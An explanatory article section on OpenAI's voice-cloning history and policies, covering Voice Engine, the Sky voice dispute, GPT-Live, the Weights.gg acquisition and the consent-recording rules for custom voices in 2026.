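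One commentator suspects that OpenAI bought Weights.gg to get rid of its unauthorised voices before a stock-market listing, though none of the reporting on the deal supports this. The suspicion is understandable, because in May OpenAI hoped to start trading as a public company by the end of the year. According to DT Next, it had also shut down Sora, a video app that had angered Hollywood by generating copyrighted characters, and hired Charles Porch from Instagram to repair its Hollywood relationships.

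OpenAI had no responsibility for the Weights.gg catalogue until it bought the company, so the purchase could only have increased its exposure to any legal claims over those voices. The purchase also couldn't remove the copies on Hugging Face, and similar sites such as Jammable were still running, so it was an ineffective way to reduce the number of celebrity voice clones online, if that was OpenAI's aim.

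A more modest version of the theory is plausible. OpenAI may have wanted the staff but refused to take on a public library of Taylor Swift and Donald Trump clones, and so asked Weights.gg to close the site first. For that to be true, the two companies must have been talking before the announcement, which nobody has shown.

### Voice Engine

According to a company statement quoted by FlowingData (2024), OpenAI developed its own voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022 and used it for the preset voices in ChatGPT and in a text-to-speech service for developers. OpenAI also said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2024), that the service launched in November 2023 with six voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor. Willison was surprised that such short samples were enough.

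OpenAI publicly showed Voice Engine's cloning ability on March 29, 2024. It said the tool could recreate a person's voice from 15 seconds of speech, but that it would limit access to early testers because of the risk of misuse, particularly in an election year (Fortune, 2024). The testers had to get the original speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. OpenAI was also considering watermarks and ways to block the voices of politicians and other prominent people, according to Picciano in *OpenAI Unveils A.I. Technology That Recreates Human Voices*.

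The public had been listening to Voice Engine for months before OpenAI announced that it was too risky to release widely. OpenAI held back the ability to add a new voice. Weights.gg let anyone with an account add one, and let other users copy it.

Despite its caution, OpenAI faced a dispute over Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices, which it withdrew in May 2024 after people compared it to the actor Scarlett Johansson's. Fortune (2024) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had encouraged the comparison by posting the word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson voices an AI assistant. Johansson said she had turned down a request to voice ChatGPT. OpenAI said Sky was the natural voice of a different actor.

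By OpenAI's account, the person who recorded the Sky voice had agreed to everything. A speaker's consent doesn't prevent a dispute with someone who sounds similar, as Ford's advertising agency learned when it hired Bette Midler's former backing singer. But a strict rule against resemblance would be unfair to actors who happen to sound like a celebrity. One user on OpenAI's developer forum objected to Sky's removal for roughly this reason, arguing that a remote resemblance shouldn't be enough to remove a voice.

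### OpenAI's voice products in 2026

A week before the Times reported the deal, OpenAI released three audio models for developers. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes one that can reason while it talks and another that translates speech from more than 70 languages into 13. An API, or application programming interface, lets developers use a company's models in their own software.

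The larger change came on July 8, when OpenAI introduced GPT-Live, a model that can listen and speak at the same time. It has nine preset voices in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says the model is "designed for conversation, not voice impersonation" and has safeguards to stop it imitating real people. On July 31 OpenAI added SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, to supported GPT-Live audio. Anyone can use OpenAI's verification tool to check a supported file for the watermark.

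OpenAI released GPT‑Live‑1 to developers on September 10 at five cents a minute, with a wider choice of accents and languages. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) directed developers who wanted a custom voice to the sales team.

| Date | Product | Whose voices people could use |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Text-to-speech service for developers | Six preset voices |
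| March 2024 | Voice Engine preview | Voices cloned from 15-second samples, for selected testers |
| July 2026 | GPT-Live in ChatGPT | Nine preset voices |
| September 2026 | GPT-Live-1 for developers | More preset voices; custom ones through the sales team |
| By October 2026 | Custom voices for GPT-Live-1 | Invented voices for all API customers; cloned ones for eligible customers |

### Who can make a custom voice now

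OpenAI has made custom voices more widely available, but mainly ones that don't copy a real person. According to OpenAI's text-to-speech guide in August 2026, only eligible customers could create custom voices, and they had to supply recordings. By October the company had added a second method, prompt-to-voice, which lets developers create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent and a smooth tone.

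OpenAI's guide to custom voices says all API customers can use this method. Creating a voice is free, and an organisation can keep up to 100. Customers can't use the description to request a child's voice or an imitation of a named person, public figure or fictional character, such as Taylor Swift or Bugs Bunny. These rules don't fully solve the problem that arose with Sky, because a customer could still describe Swift's accent, pitch and tone without naming her. A few general words are unlikely to reproduce her voice closely, though.

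OpenAI still limits cloning from a recording to customers it approves. Access is somewhat more open than in 2024, because any business can now apply through the sales team and the guide explains the whole procedure, though not which businesses qualify.

An approved customer has to supply two recordings:

- In the consent recording, the speaker reads a set sentence declaring that they own the voice and agree to OpenAI making a synthetic model of it. The sentence is available in 16 languages, and the system rejects any change to the wording.
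- The sample shows how the voice should sound. For GPT-Live it should last 10 to 60 seconds and contain at least five seconds of actual speech. It must come from the same person as the consent recording.

This check would stop a fan who has only a recording of an interview with Taylor Swift. But OpenAI publishes the sentence in advance, so someone could generate it with a clone made using another company's software, then submit a matching sample from the same clone. OpenAI also approves customers, which provides some protection because a business that has dealt with the sales team is easier to identify than an anonymous user.

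The limits would also prevent a customer from using the service to build a library like Weights.gg. Each organisation can create at most 20 voices from recordings. Customers receive an ID for each voice instead of a model file. The voice stays on OpenAI's servers, and the ID stops working if the voice is deleted or revoked. OpenAI can therefore withdraw a clone from everyone who uses it, which Weights.gg couldn't do once people had downloaded a model.
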